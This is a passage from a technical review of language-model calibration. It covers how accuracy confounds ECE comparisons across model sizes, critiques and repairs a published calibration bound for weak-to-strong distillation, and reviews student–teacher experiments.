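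Temperature scaling does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. It can lower a stated confidence from above 0.5 to nearly 0.5, but never below it. A model that always states more than 0.5 and is right less than half the time keeps an ECE of at least $0.5 - a$, where $a$ is its accuracy. For the smallest Qwen model on TruthfulQA, this limit is 0.276, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.283. Platt scaling can also shift every confidence up or down, so it has no such limit. On ARC, it gave the smallest Qwen model an ECE of 0.022 and the largest 0.033, so the larger model's advantage disappeared.

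### Why confidence changes less than accuracy

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this hard-easy effect in eleven assistants and reasoning models. Overall, their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

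Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation of the hard-easy effect over one based on motives. Difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only to the extent that the person or model detects it, so confidence falls less than accuracy when a test gets harder. A larger model taking the same test is much like a smaller model taking an easier one, so the effect would lower the larger model's ECE as long as both models are overconfident.

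The effect also appears when the model stays the same and only the language of the questions changes. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that return a probability for each option. On the same questions in 13 other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. For each model, they found the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were right. In Tamil, only 90% of the answers above that threshold were right. A user who relied on the threshold would therefore see twice the error rate in Tamil, so a difference in ECE that comes from accuracy is not just an artefact.

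To study confidence separately, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test on which accuracy could hardly vary. Each question gives a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 54.5%.

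The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, at 48.4%. It had an ECE of 0.142, compared with 0.185 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model was 5 points more accurate but 12 points more confident. This is one pair of models on one unusual task, but it shows that a larger model can have higher ECE when its extra knowledge helps little.

### Three ways to control for accuracy

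Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose three adjusted comparisons for models that differ in accuracy.

Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have the same accuracy on those questions. In the experiments, this kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.

Distribution-aligned comparison keeps all the questions but changes how much each counts. To bring a model with accuracy $a_A$ down to a lower accuracy $a_B$, it uses the weights

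$$w_{\text{right}} = \frac{a_B}{a_A}, \qquad w_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1 - a_B}{1 - a_A}.$$

Going from 80% to 60%, each right answer counts 0.75 times and each wrong answer counts twice.

Candidate-aligned comparison pools two models' answers to each question, and each model then rates how likely every answer in the pool is to be correct. This measures how well a model judges answers in general, including ones it would not have given.

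The researchers compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5 (7 billion and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 billion and 120 billion). They used five datasets and measured confidence by stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. The table shows ECE for stated confidence on 1,500 trivia questions, with the smaller model's figure first.

| Models | Accuracy | Unadjusted | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
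|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 41.4%, 71.7% | 0.328, 0.206 | 0.270, 0.276 | 0.328, 0.400 | 0.284, 0.186 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.9%, 79.1% | 0.299, 0.189 | 0.183, 0.183 | 0.299, 0.295 | 0.236, 0.188 |
| GPT-OSS | 60.3%, 78.8% | 0.250, 0.118 | 0.270, 0.114 | 0.311, 0.170 | 0.257, 0.114 |

All three larger models had lower ECE before adjustment. After distribution alignment, the smaller Qwen2.5 model had clearly lower ECE than the larger one. For Llama 3.1, the difference nearly disappeared under both instance and distribution alignment. The larger GPT-OSS model had substantially lower ECE in every column, so higher accuracy does not fully explain its advantage.

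Depending on the setting, adjustment reversed the ranking in 0% to 53% of the size comparisons. Each setting has only 15 comparisons (three pairs of models on five datasets), so 53% is 8 of them. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.670 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE, meaning that the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. Only 15 of the 40 cases in that correlation compare sizes, and the other 25 compare the same model with more and less reasoning.

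Many of the reversals were also uncertain. Across both kinds of comparison, 122 of the 265 reversals appeared in at least 95% of 2,000 resamples of the questions. Under a stricter test that required both the original and the adjusted difference to be statistically clear, the share of cases with at least one reversal in ECE dropped from 72% to 26%.

### How the correction can create a reversal

Two hypothetical models illustrate a problem with distribution alignment. This objection does not come from a published critique of the method. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Model B gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so both have an ECE of 0.

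Reweighting A's answers to 60% accuracy makes the 80 right answers out of 100 count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones count as 40. A's confidence is still 0.8, so its adjusted ECE is 0.2. If B had given a confidence of 0.65 instead of 0.6, its ECE would be 0.05, and the adjustment would reverse the ranking in favour of B, even though only A is perfectly calibrated.

The problem is not limited to models with constant confidence. If answers given with confidence $p$ are right with probability $p$, then after reweighting their accuracy becomes

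$$\frac{w_{\text{right}}\,p}{w_{\text{right}}\,p + w_{\text{wrong}}\,(1-p)}.$$

If correct answers are weighted by 0.75 and incorrect ones by 2, a calibrated model's accuracy on answers given with 90% confidence becomes 0.77. Weighting leaves accuracy unchanged only at confidences of exactly 0 and 1, so a calibrated model that gives any other confidence will look overconfident when its accuracy is adjusted downwards.

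Instance alignment can also make calibrated models such as A and B look miscalibrated. If A gets right everything that B gets right, both are right on 60% of the questions and both are wrong on 20%, so accuracy on those questions is 75%. A's ECE becomes 0.05 and B's becomes 0.15. In this example, the two adjustments favour different models.

Candidate alignment avoids this problem because it does not select or weight answers by whether they are correct. But it changes the task, and a model calibrated on its own answers may not be calibrated on another model's.

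Yang, Zhang and colleagues state that distribution alignment assumes a model's confidence on right answers, and its confidence on wrong ones, would each be distributed in much the same way at the new accuracy as at the old one. This would hold if A still gave 0.8 to questions that it got right only 60% of the time, but not if its confidence fell on harder questions, as a well-calibrated model's should. The adjusted figure therefore describes a hypothetical model that is right less often but is no more cautious.

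Statisticians have studied the general problem in weather and economic forecasting. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster with the best possible information and an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to the best forecast. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

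They also describe a proof that a scoring rule which rewards honest probabilities stops doing so when its weights depend on the outcome. For example, model A's answers are right 80% of the time, but it would get its best weighted Brier score by giving a probability of 0.6. Ordinary ECE groups cases by the forecast, which does not cause this problem.

This does not show that the reversals in the experiments are artefacts. Unlike model A, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was badly overconfident on trivia before any adjustment. But an unknown part of its adjusted ECE of 0.400 comes from the weights. Recalibrating the model before applying the same weights would give an estimate of that part.

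### Matching questions by difficulty

The study that comes closest to answering this question compares languages instead of model sizes. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared the confidence of seven models on exam questions in English and in translations into 16 African languages. Accuracy in the African languages was half that in English, and AUROC, based on token probabilities, was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English.

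Grimbly tried several ways to make the comparison fairer. One, a cruder form of distribution alignment, was to discard correct English answers at random until accuracy matched. This left the gap in AUROC unchanged, as theory predicts, because AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers. Keeping only the hardest English questions, measured by the errors of more than 5,000 other models, brought the gap close to zero. On those questions, confidence in English was also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

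ECE changed even more. Across all questions, it was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. But it was 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, because the models answered many of those confidently and wrongly.

Grimbly then compared the languages within ten bands of questions that were equally difficult in English. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on how Grimbly measured difficulty and weighted the bands. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages in almost every band, so the remaining gap could mean either that their confidence was less informative in those languages or that the questions were harder for them. Grimbly writes that matching accuracy and matching difficulty "answer different questions", and recommends reporting a difficulty-adjusted gap alongside the unadjusted one.

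Researchers could use the same design to compare model sizes, rating each question's difficulty by the errors of unrelated models and then comparing a small and a large model within each difficulty band. Unlike distribution alignment, this method does not use the compared models' own right and wrong answers to choose the weights. It is not neutral either, because a model can be calibrated over a mixture of questions and still be overconfident on the hard ones. The comparison would show whether the larger model's lower ECE extends to hard questions or comes mainly from easy ones.

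### Measures that try to leave accuracy out

AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, even though a change in accuracy does not by itself change AUROC. Grimbly found that accuracy and AUROC lay close to a single curve across 287 combinations of model and language. A larger model may therefore have a higher AUROC partly because the questions are easier for it.

Measures of "metacognitive efficiency", borrowed from psychology, try to correct for differences in accuracy. One of them, the M-ratio, takes a score for how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and divides it by a score for how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means the model's confidence uses all the available information. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the approach but notes that recent work has challenged the long-held view that the ratio is independent of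 ability.

Such measures can also depend heavily on how researchers mark the answers. Early versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reported that more accurate models used their information less efficiently, and that ranking the models by accuracy on TriviaQA exactly reversed their ranking by efficiency. But the automatic marking was biased by answer length. After correction, the correlation between accuracy and efficiency was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on another set of questions, and the paper withdrew the finding.

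Minderer and colleagues used a simpler adjustment for their image classifiers. They fitted a straight line relating each calibration measure to error rate, then compared how far each model lay above or below the line. This shows which models are better calibrated than others of similar accuracy. The method works well across many model families, but within one family, size and accuracy usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

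Log loss can reveal that a model gives every answer the same confidence, which reporting accuracy next to ECE does not. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, making an image classifier's confidence constant lowered its ECE from 0.094 to 0.002 and left its accuracy at 85.1%, but raised its log loss from 0.65 to 1.45.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 private questions and found that larger scale generally improved calibration. But it measured calibration with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. The most accurate model did not have the best score, so differences in stated confidence also affected the scores.

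### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Can a user take the larger model's confidence at face value on these questions? | Unadjusted ECE on the same questions |
| Did ECE change because of confidence or accuracy? | Average confidence and accuracy, reported separately |
| Is the larger model more confident when the two are equally likely to be right? | A test that fixes the achievable accuracy, such as LifeEval |
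| How confident are the models in mistakes they share? | The questions that both got wrong |
| What if the larger model were right less often but no more cautious? | Distribution-aligned ECE |
| Which model better judges a given answer? | Candidate-aligned ECE or Brier score |
| Whose confidence is better at revealing errors? | AUROC within bands of equal difficulty |

Unadjusted ECE is the relevant figure for someone choosing which model to use, even if the larger model's improvement comes from accuracy, because the user will see that model's actual answers, not a sample reweighted to contain more mistakes. The larger model's advantage may disappear on harder questions, so the test should resemble the questions the user expects to ask.

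A lower ECE is not enough to show that larger models are better at recognizing their own uncertainty. Shen's larger Gemma models had much lower ECE than the smaller ones, but their stated confidence on science questions was still almost useless for finding mistakes. The evidence would be much stronger if the larger model's confidence were lower on the questions it was likely to get wrong, and if this held at each level of difficulty.

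## What theory says about a student's calibration

Training on a teacher's labels rewards a student for predicting those labels, including the wrong ones. If the student learns to do this well, its confidence in an answer matches the chance that the teacher gives that answer. That chance can be quite different from the chance that the answer is correct.

### Learning the rule or copying the errors

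Suppose a teacher labels emails as spam or not spam, and 20% of its hard labels are wrong. In the simplest case, the errors are random and don't depend on the email. The labels then match the true rule 80% of the time, so a student that learns this rule minimizes its log loss on them by giving the correct label a probability of 0.8. On new emails, the student is always right but its confidence is only 0.8, so it is underconfident by 0.2.

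Now suppose the teacher's errors follow a pattern. Newsletters make up 20% of the emails, and the teacher labels them all as spam even though they are all legitimate. A student that learns this pattern can predict every one of the teacher's labels with a confidence of 1.0. Only 80% of those labels are correct, so the student is overconfident by 0.2.

In both cases the student is perfectly calibrated to the teacher's labels, so its average confidence equals its rate of agreement with them. The table also includes a student whose teacher makes half its errors on newsletters and half at random on other emails.

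| What the student learns | Agreement with teacher | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule, because all errors are random | 80% | 0.8 | 100% | 0.2 |
| The true rule, except on newsletters | 90% | 0.9 | 90% | 0.2 |
| All the teacher's errors | 100% | 1.0 | 80% | 0.2 |

The middle student is always wrong about newsletters, with a confidence of 1.0, and always right about everything else, with a confidence of 0.89. It still looks calibrated if one compares only its average confidence with its accuracy.

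Compared with hard labels, a calibrated teacher's soft labels improve the calibration of a student that copies the teacher's errors, but make a student that corrects them more underconfident. Suppose the teacher always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. A student that copies these probabilities exactly is also calibrated. But if the errors are random and the student learns the true rule, the teacher gives the true label a probability of 0.8 on 80% of emails and 0.2 on the other 20%. The student learns the average, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It is then always right with a confidence of 0.68, so it is underconfident by 0.32.

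Real students can do some of each, which is why Burns and colleagues study imitation of a supervisor's mistakes. The examples also assume that the student learns general patterns. A student that makes many passes over a small set of labels can memorize even the random errors, and its confidence on new emails may then exceed its agreement with the teacher.

### A proposed limit on the difference

Yao and colleagues look for a limit that holds whatever kind of errors the teacher makes. They measure calibration with marginal calibration error, which they adapt from Kumar and colleagues. It checks the probability of every label, whereas the usual ECE checks only the chosen one:

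$$\text{MCE}(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|F_i(X) - P\big(Y = i \mid F_i(X)\big)\right|\,\right].$$

Here $F_i(X)$ is the probability that model $F$ assigns to label $i$ for input $X$, and $k$ is the number of labels. For example, if a model always assigns three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its marginal calibration error is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. With two labels, the two terms are equal, so the total is twice the ECE of one label's probability.

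The other ingredient is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher $T$ and the student $S$:

$$d = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i(X)\,\ln\frac{T_i(X)}{S_i(X)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities is zero only if they are the same. If the teacher gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.044. Training the student on the teacher's soft labels with log loss reduces this divergence, because the rest of the loss depends only on the teacher.

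Theorem 2 of the paper states that

$$\left|\text{MCE}(S) - \text{MCE}(T)\right| \le 2\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}.$$

Yao and colleagues conclude from it that a student can be well calibrated only if its teacher is acceptably calibrated, because otherwise the student inherits the teacher's error as $d$ approaches zero. They also conclude that the more closely the student imitates the teacher, the closer their calibration errors become. The case to avoid is therefore a student that overfits the labels of a poorly calibrated teacher.

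They also suggest a trade-off in teacher size. Citing Guo and colleagues, they note that models with larger capacity may have higher calibration error. A larger teacher might then agree more closely with the student but be worse calibrated, so no teacher would minimize both $\text{MCE}(T)$ and the disagreement term.

This depends on the 2017 pattern, which most base language models do not follow, although some models fine-tuned on small datasets do. Even where the pattern holds, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the student's error. For example, if a small teacher has a marginal calibration error of 0.10 and a divergence of 0.05 from its student, the limit is 0.54. For a larger teacher with an error of 0.16 and a divergence of 0.02, the limit is 0.44. Both limits are so far above the teachers' own errors that they are little help in predicting which student would be better calibrated.

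The formula is useful only when the two models give nearly the same predictions. To keep the change in marginal calibration error below 0.1, or 0.05 in terms of ECE, $d$ must be below about 0.0025. If the teacher gives every input a probability of 0.5, the student's probabilities can then differ from the teacher's by only about 0.035 on average.

### How the proof works

Let $p^*_i(x)$ be the true probability of label $i$ for input $x$. The proof begins with the equation

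$$\text{MCE}(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|F_i(X) - p^*_i(X)\right|\right],$$

which treats marginal calibration error as the average distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

The triangle inequality comes next. On any input, the student's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the teacher plus the teacher's distance from the truth. Averaging over inputs gives

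$$\text{MCE}(S) - \text{MCE}(T) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|S_i(X) - T_i(X)\right|\right].$$

The sum on the right is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of labels. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality bounds this distance by $\sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence on that input. This function of $D$ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its average over all inputs is at most its value at the average divergence $d$. Swapping the student and teacher proves the bound in the other direction.

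The opening equation is wrong, although every step after it is correct. Marginal calibration error compares a model's prediction with the frequency of the label among all inputs that receive the same prediction. The equation replaces this frequency with the label's true probability for each input. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but each forecast is 0.5 away from that day's true probability of 0 or 1.

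### A counterexample to Theorem 2

The following counterexample does not come from a published critique of the theorem. It uses the example with which Błasiok and colleagues show that exact ECE can jump: two equally likely inputs have labels 0 and 1, and moving a model's predictions from 0.5 for both to 0.49 and 0.51 raises its ECE from 0 to 0.49. Let the first set of predictions be the teacher's and the second the student's. The divergence between them is

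$$d = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 - 4 \times 0.01^2\right) \approx 0.0002,$$

so Theorem 2 allows a difference of about 0.028.

| | Teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration error | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average distance from the true probabilities, summed over labels | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Limit in Theorem 2 | | | 0.028 |

The student's marginal calibration error is about 35 times the limit. The proof replaces this error with another quantity, which changes by 0.02, which is within the limit.

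The lower limit fails too. If the teacher gives 0.49 and 0.51 and the student gives 0.5 for both, the theorem puts the student's error at 0.95 or more, but the actual error is 0. A student can avoid nearly all of its teacher's exact calibration error by smoothing out tiny differences between the teacher's predictions.

A different formula in $d$ would not solve the problem. If the student's predictions are $0.5 - \varepsilon$ and $0.5 + \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$, the divergence is about $2\varepsilon^2$ and the student's marginal calibration error is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the divergence approaches 0 and the error approaches 1.

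The problem also occurs when predictions are far from 0.5. Suppose a teacher gives label 1 a probability of 0.8 on every input, and 80% of the inputs have that label. Its student knows a little more from pretraining, and gives 0.81 when the label is 1 and 0.76 when it is 0. That small difference is enough to break the bound. The divergence is about 0.0012, which limits the student's marginal calibration error to 0.07, but the actual error is 0.61.

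The opening equation does hold if a model never gives two inputs the same probability, because each input is then alone in its group. Błasiok and colleagues argue that this is likely for neural networks. But relying on this condition makes the theorem less useful, because even a teacher whose predictions differ from 0.5 only in the ninth decimal place would then count as badly miscalibrated. Binned ECE doesn't solve the problem, because a tiny change in predictions can also change it abruptly.

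The error appears in more than one draft. Yao and colleagues published the first version in February 2025. A revised version reworks the results on regression but states Theorem 2 and its interpretation in the same words, and its proof contains the faulty equation.

### What the proof does establish

Without the opening equation, the rest of the proof still limits how much the average distance from the true probabilities can change. When every question has one correct answer, this distance, summed over the labels, is twice the probability that the model gives to wrong answers. The student's average probability for the correct answer therefore differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$. In the two-input example, this average rises by 0.01, from 0.50 to 0.51, and the limit is 0.014.

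This is a valid result about how good the student's probabilities are, but it does not isolate calibration. A student can give more probability to correct answers by being more accurate, less underconfident, or both.

### A repaired bound

A bound does hold if we replace exact calibration error with distance from calibration, the average amount the predictions would have to change to be perfectly calibrated. The derivation below is not from the paper or a published correction, but it uses only standard steps.

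Suppose there are two labels, and let $t(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to label 1. Distance from calibration never changes by more than the predictions do on average. In symbols, if $g$ is the perfectly calibrated predictor nearest to the teacher, the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{dCE}(s) \le \mathbb{E}|s - g| \le \mathbb{E}|s - t| + \mathbb{E}|t - g| = \mathbb{E}|s - t| + \text{dCE}(t).$$

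The same holds with the roles exchanged.

Pinsker's inequality connects $\mathbb{E}|s - t|$ to the KL divergence. On each input, it states that

$$|s(x) - t(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{D(x)}{2}},$$

where $D(x)$ is the divergence between the teacher and the student on that input. The square root is concave, so Jensen's inequality again allows the average divergence to replace the individual ones:

$$\left|\text{dCE}(s) - \text{dCE}(t)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}.$$

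In the two-input example, the distance rises from 0 to 0.01, which is almost exactly the limit. In the example with predictions of 0.81 and 0.76, changing both back to 0.8 would calibrate the student at an average distance of 0.016, below the limit of 0.024.

A similar bound holds for smooth calibration error, which is easier to measure. Gopalan and Hu bound how fast this error can change by changing the model's prediction in two steps, first in the gap between outcome and prediction, then in the weight on that gap. Each step changes the total by at most the average difference between the old and new predictions, so by Pinsker's inequality smooth calibration error changes by at most $\sqrt{2d}$.

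| Average divergence $d$ | Limit on change in distance from calibration | Limit on change in smooth calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The limits are still loose when the models clearly disagree. For divergences above about 1.6, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a tighter upper limit on the change in distance from calibration than Pinsker's does.

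The repaired bound supports a weaker version of what Yao and colleagues conclude. A student that imitates its teacher very closely ends up about as far from calibration as the teacher, even though their exact ECEs may differ greatly. One can also estimate $d$ without knowing the correct labels, which is useful when nobody can check the answers. The estimate must come from new inputs, because a student that has memorized its training labels can have a low divergence on the training inputs and a high one elsewhere.

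### Confidence in the chosen answer

The repaired bound applies to the probability of a fixed label, such as "spam". It can fail for the model's confidence in whichever answer it chooses, which is what users usually care about. A small change in the probabilities can switch the student from a wrong answer to a right one.

The student that learned the true rule from soft labels is an example. Its teacher gave a confidence of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time, so the teacher's distance from calibration was 0. The average divergence between teacher and student is 0.126, which gives a limit of 0.25. But the student is always right with a confidence of 0.68, and the only calibrated confidence for answers that are always right is 1, so the student's distance from calibration is 0.32.

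Adding the share of questions on which the two models choose different answers, $u$, restores the bound:

$$\left|\text{dCE}_{\text{conf}}(S) - \text{dCE}_{\text{conf}}(T)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{d}{2}} + u,$$

where $\text{dCE}_{\text{conf}}$ is the distance from calibration for confidence in the chosen answer. Where both models choose the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, and only their confidence can differ. Where they choose different answers, correctness can change too, but this adds at most $u$ to the distance. The formula works for any number of labels. For the student above, $u$ is 0.2 and the limit is 0.45.

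The limit still doesn't determine whether a student will be underconfident or overconfident. A student can become underconfident by correcting its teacher's random errors, or overconfident by giving the teacher's answers more confidently than the teacher did.

### Close imitation also limits improvement

Developers want a strong student to do better than its teacher, and this requires some disagreement. In Theorem 1, Yao and colleagues measure a model's loss $L$ by the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. When each question has one correct answer, this is the ordinary log loss. They state that

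$$\left|L(S) - L(T)\right| \le C\sqrt{d},$$

where $C$ depends on the lowest probability, $\gamma$, that either model gives to any label. They describe a paradox: a large improvement needs a large $d$, but training the student means making $d$ small.

The published proof of this theorem also has a gap. It relies on an inequality that requires the same auxiliary function for both models, but then uses a different function for each. In this case the theorem itself survives. If two probabilities are both at least $\gamma$, their logarithms differ by at most $1/\gamma$ times the difference between the probabilities. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality proves the bound with

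$$C = \frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{2}},$$

which is smaller than the constant in the paper. This shorter argument, like the repaired calibration bound, is not in the paper.

The limit is often too high to be useful. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, $C$ is about 71, and the loss can change by up to 7.1 when the divergence is 0.01. By comparison, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two labels has a log loss of only 0.69.

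Theorem 1 also limits log loss but not accuracy. In the two-input example, the teacher can only guess, while the student always gives the correct label a slightly higher probability. Accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 100% with a divergence of 0.0002, while log loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.673.

A student can correct the teacher's mistakes with so little divergence only where the teacher is nearly undecided. For a question with two options, the table shows the smallest divergence at which the student can give the correct label the same probability as the teacher's wrong one. To choose the correct label, the student must diverge slightly more.

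| Teacher's probability for the wrong label | Divergence needed on that question |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 |

An overconfident teacher's mistakes are therefore harder to correct, because the student incurs a higher training loss for each one it corrects. This is another reason to want a calibrated teacher, besides the risk that the student inherits the teacher's calibration error.

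Other results connect the student's improvement more directly to its disagreement with the teacher. In a regression setting, Yao and colleagues prove that the student's loss is lower than the teacher's by at least the divergence between the two models. The proof assumes that the student can represent the true function and that the functions it can represent form a convex set, meaning that the set includes any weighted average of two of its members. It also assumes a reversed training loss, which measures the divergence from the student to the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias–Variance Decomposition* drops the convexity requirement and shows that the expected difference in loss between student and teacher depends on the expected misfit between them.

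A student improves on its teacher by disagreeing with it, but this disagreement also loosens the limit on the student's calibration. Suppose a teacher gives 0.9 to the wrong label on a fifth of the questions, and the student corrects all these mistakes but copies the teacher elsewhere. The average divergence is then at least 0.07, so the repaired bound allows the distance from calibration of the student's confidence to differ from the teacher's by 0.39 or more. The theory therefore constrains calibration tightly only for students that hardly improve on their teachers.

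## What experiments show about students trained by weaker teachers

When Yao and colleagues trained language models on the labels of smaller ones, the larger students had higher ECE. Further training lowered their ECE towards the teacher's but also made them less accurate. Other weak-to-strong experiments tend to report accuracy or agreement with the teacher instead of ECE, so conclusions about those students' calibration are partly inference.

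### Eight models and one preference dataset

Yao and colleagues used CAI-Harmless, a dataset in which each prompt comes with two replies, one preferred for its harmlessness and the other rejected. The model has to predict which reply was preferred. The researchers drew three separate random sets of 4,000 examples. The teacher trained on the true preferences in the first set and then labelled the second, which the students trained on. The third set was for testing.

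The models were the four sizes of GPT-2 (Base, Medium, Large and XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters) and four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model gives both replies a score, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that reply A is better than reply B:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. The teacher passed this probability on as a soft label, and the student trained to minimize its KL divergence from the teacher. In the main experiment, the students went through the 4,000 examples once in batches of 32, which amounts to 125 updates.

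Each student was more accurate with a larger teacher, but its ECE fell and then rose as the teacher grew. Yao and colleagues interpret this U shape as a sign of the trade-off they propose between the teacher's calibration and its agreement with the student. However, a U shape needs at least three teachers, and only the largest student in each family has three smaller teachers. That is too few points to establish the shape with much confidence, let alone to distinguish this explanation from others.

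In a separate experiment, the smallest model in each family taught the three larger ones for an increasing number of passes.

| Teacher | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.45% | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 Base | 90.95% | 0.042 |

With more passes, the students' accuracy and ECE both fell towards these values. GPT-2 XL ended up less accurate than GPT-2 Base. Imitation alone cannot explain this, because a perfect copy of the teacher would be as accurate as the teacher. GPT-2 XL probably also fitted details of its 4,000 training labels that did not carry over to new examples.

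Yao and colleagues take the convergence as support for their calibration theorem. The theorem is false for exact ECE, but the corrected bound predicts a similar convergence in distance from calibration.

### Whether accuracy or training length explains the trend

The higher ECE of larger students probably has a different cause from the similar pattern found in 2017. The 2017 image classifiers became overconfident while training on the same hard labels hundreds of times, whereas these students saw each example once. The students' labels were also soft, so if the teacher gave a reply a probability of 0.8, the student's loss on that example was lowest at 0.8 and rose if the student was more confident. This may be why extra passes lowered ECE here, although they usually raise it in models trained on hard labels.

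Higher accuracy could produce the trend if the students were underconfident. The teachers' own figures don't show whether the teachers were overconfident or underconfident. If all of Pythia-70M's calibration error has the same sign, its average confidence was either about 87.5% or about 97.4%. This table uses invented students to illustrate the case where it was 87.5% and the students copied that confidence level while correcting some of Pythia-70M's mistakes.

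| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.45% | 87.5% | 0.049 |
| Smaller student | 94% | 88% | 0.06 |
| Larger student | 96% | 88% | 0.08 |

The larger student has higher ECE only because it is right more often. If more training makes it repeat more of the teacher's mistakes, its accuracy and ECE will both fall, as they did in the experiment.

This account fits Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to imitate them and had trained on the same labels. With soft labels, a student that corrects its teacher's errors tends to be underconfident, so larger students could be more underconfident than smaller ones.

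The larger students could still be overconfident if their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Their average confidence would show which explanation is right. An ECE higher than the student's error rate would also show this, because overconfidence alone cannot produce one.

All the students in the main experiment made one pass with the same learning rate, so the number of passes cannot directly explain the difference between sizes. But larger models may learn more from each update. After 125 updates, the small students may still have been learning the task while the large ones were already learning their teacher's mistakes. Comparing the students at equal agreement with the teacher, as well as after equal numbers of passes, would help separate these effects. The ECE of each student when trained on true labels is also needed to determine how much of the trend comes from the weak teacher.

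Chance probably does not explain the teachers' miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model with similar accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.01 on 4,000 test examples sorted into ten equal-mass bins. The bigger limitation is that the task was easy. A 70-million-parameter model got more than 92% of it right, which left the students little room to improve. The experiment shows that larger students can have higher ECE on one easy task, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters that were already old in 2025. It cannot show what happens on a task that the teacher mostly fails, the case that matters most for supervising more capable systems.

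### How quickly students pick up their teachers' errors

A student can learn its teacher's mistakes even in a single pass over the data. Burns and colleagues trained students from the GPT-4 family on the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, which also consists of comparisons between replies. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass. The student had learned to predict the teacher's errors rather than memorizing examples, since it had seen none of them twice.

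To measure how much this lowers performance, they use the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its teacher as a share of the gain it would have made with true labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 70%, and the same student trained with true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Stopping training at the best moment, which can only be identified with true labels, raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points on the reward-model data and, on 22 language tasks, by 15 percentage points over the model at the end of training.

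*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds a similar sequence in a mathematical analysis of two small image networks. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but too much training can then undo some of the improvement. If the student's confidence also moves towards the teacher's during this time, the best point to stop training for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. In the experiment with extra passes, ECE was still improving while accuracy got worse.

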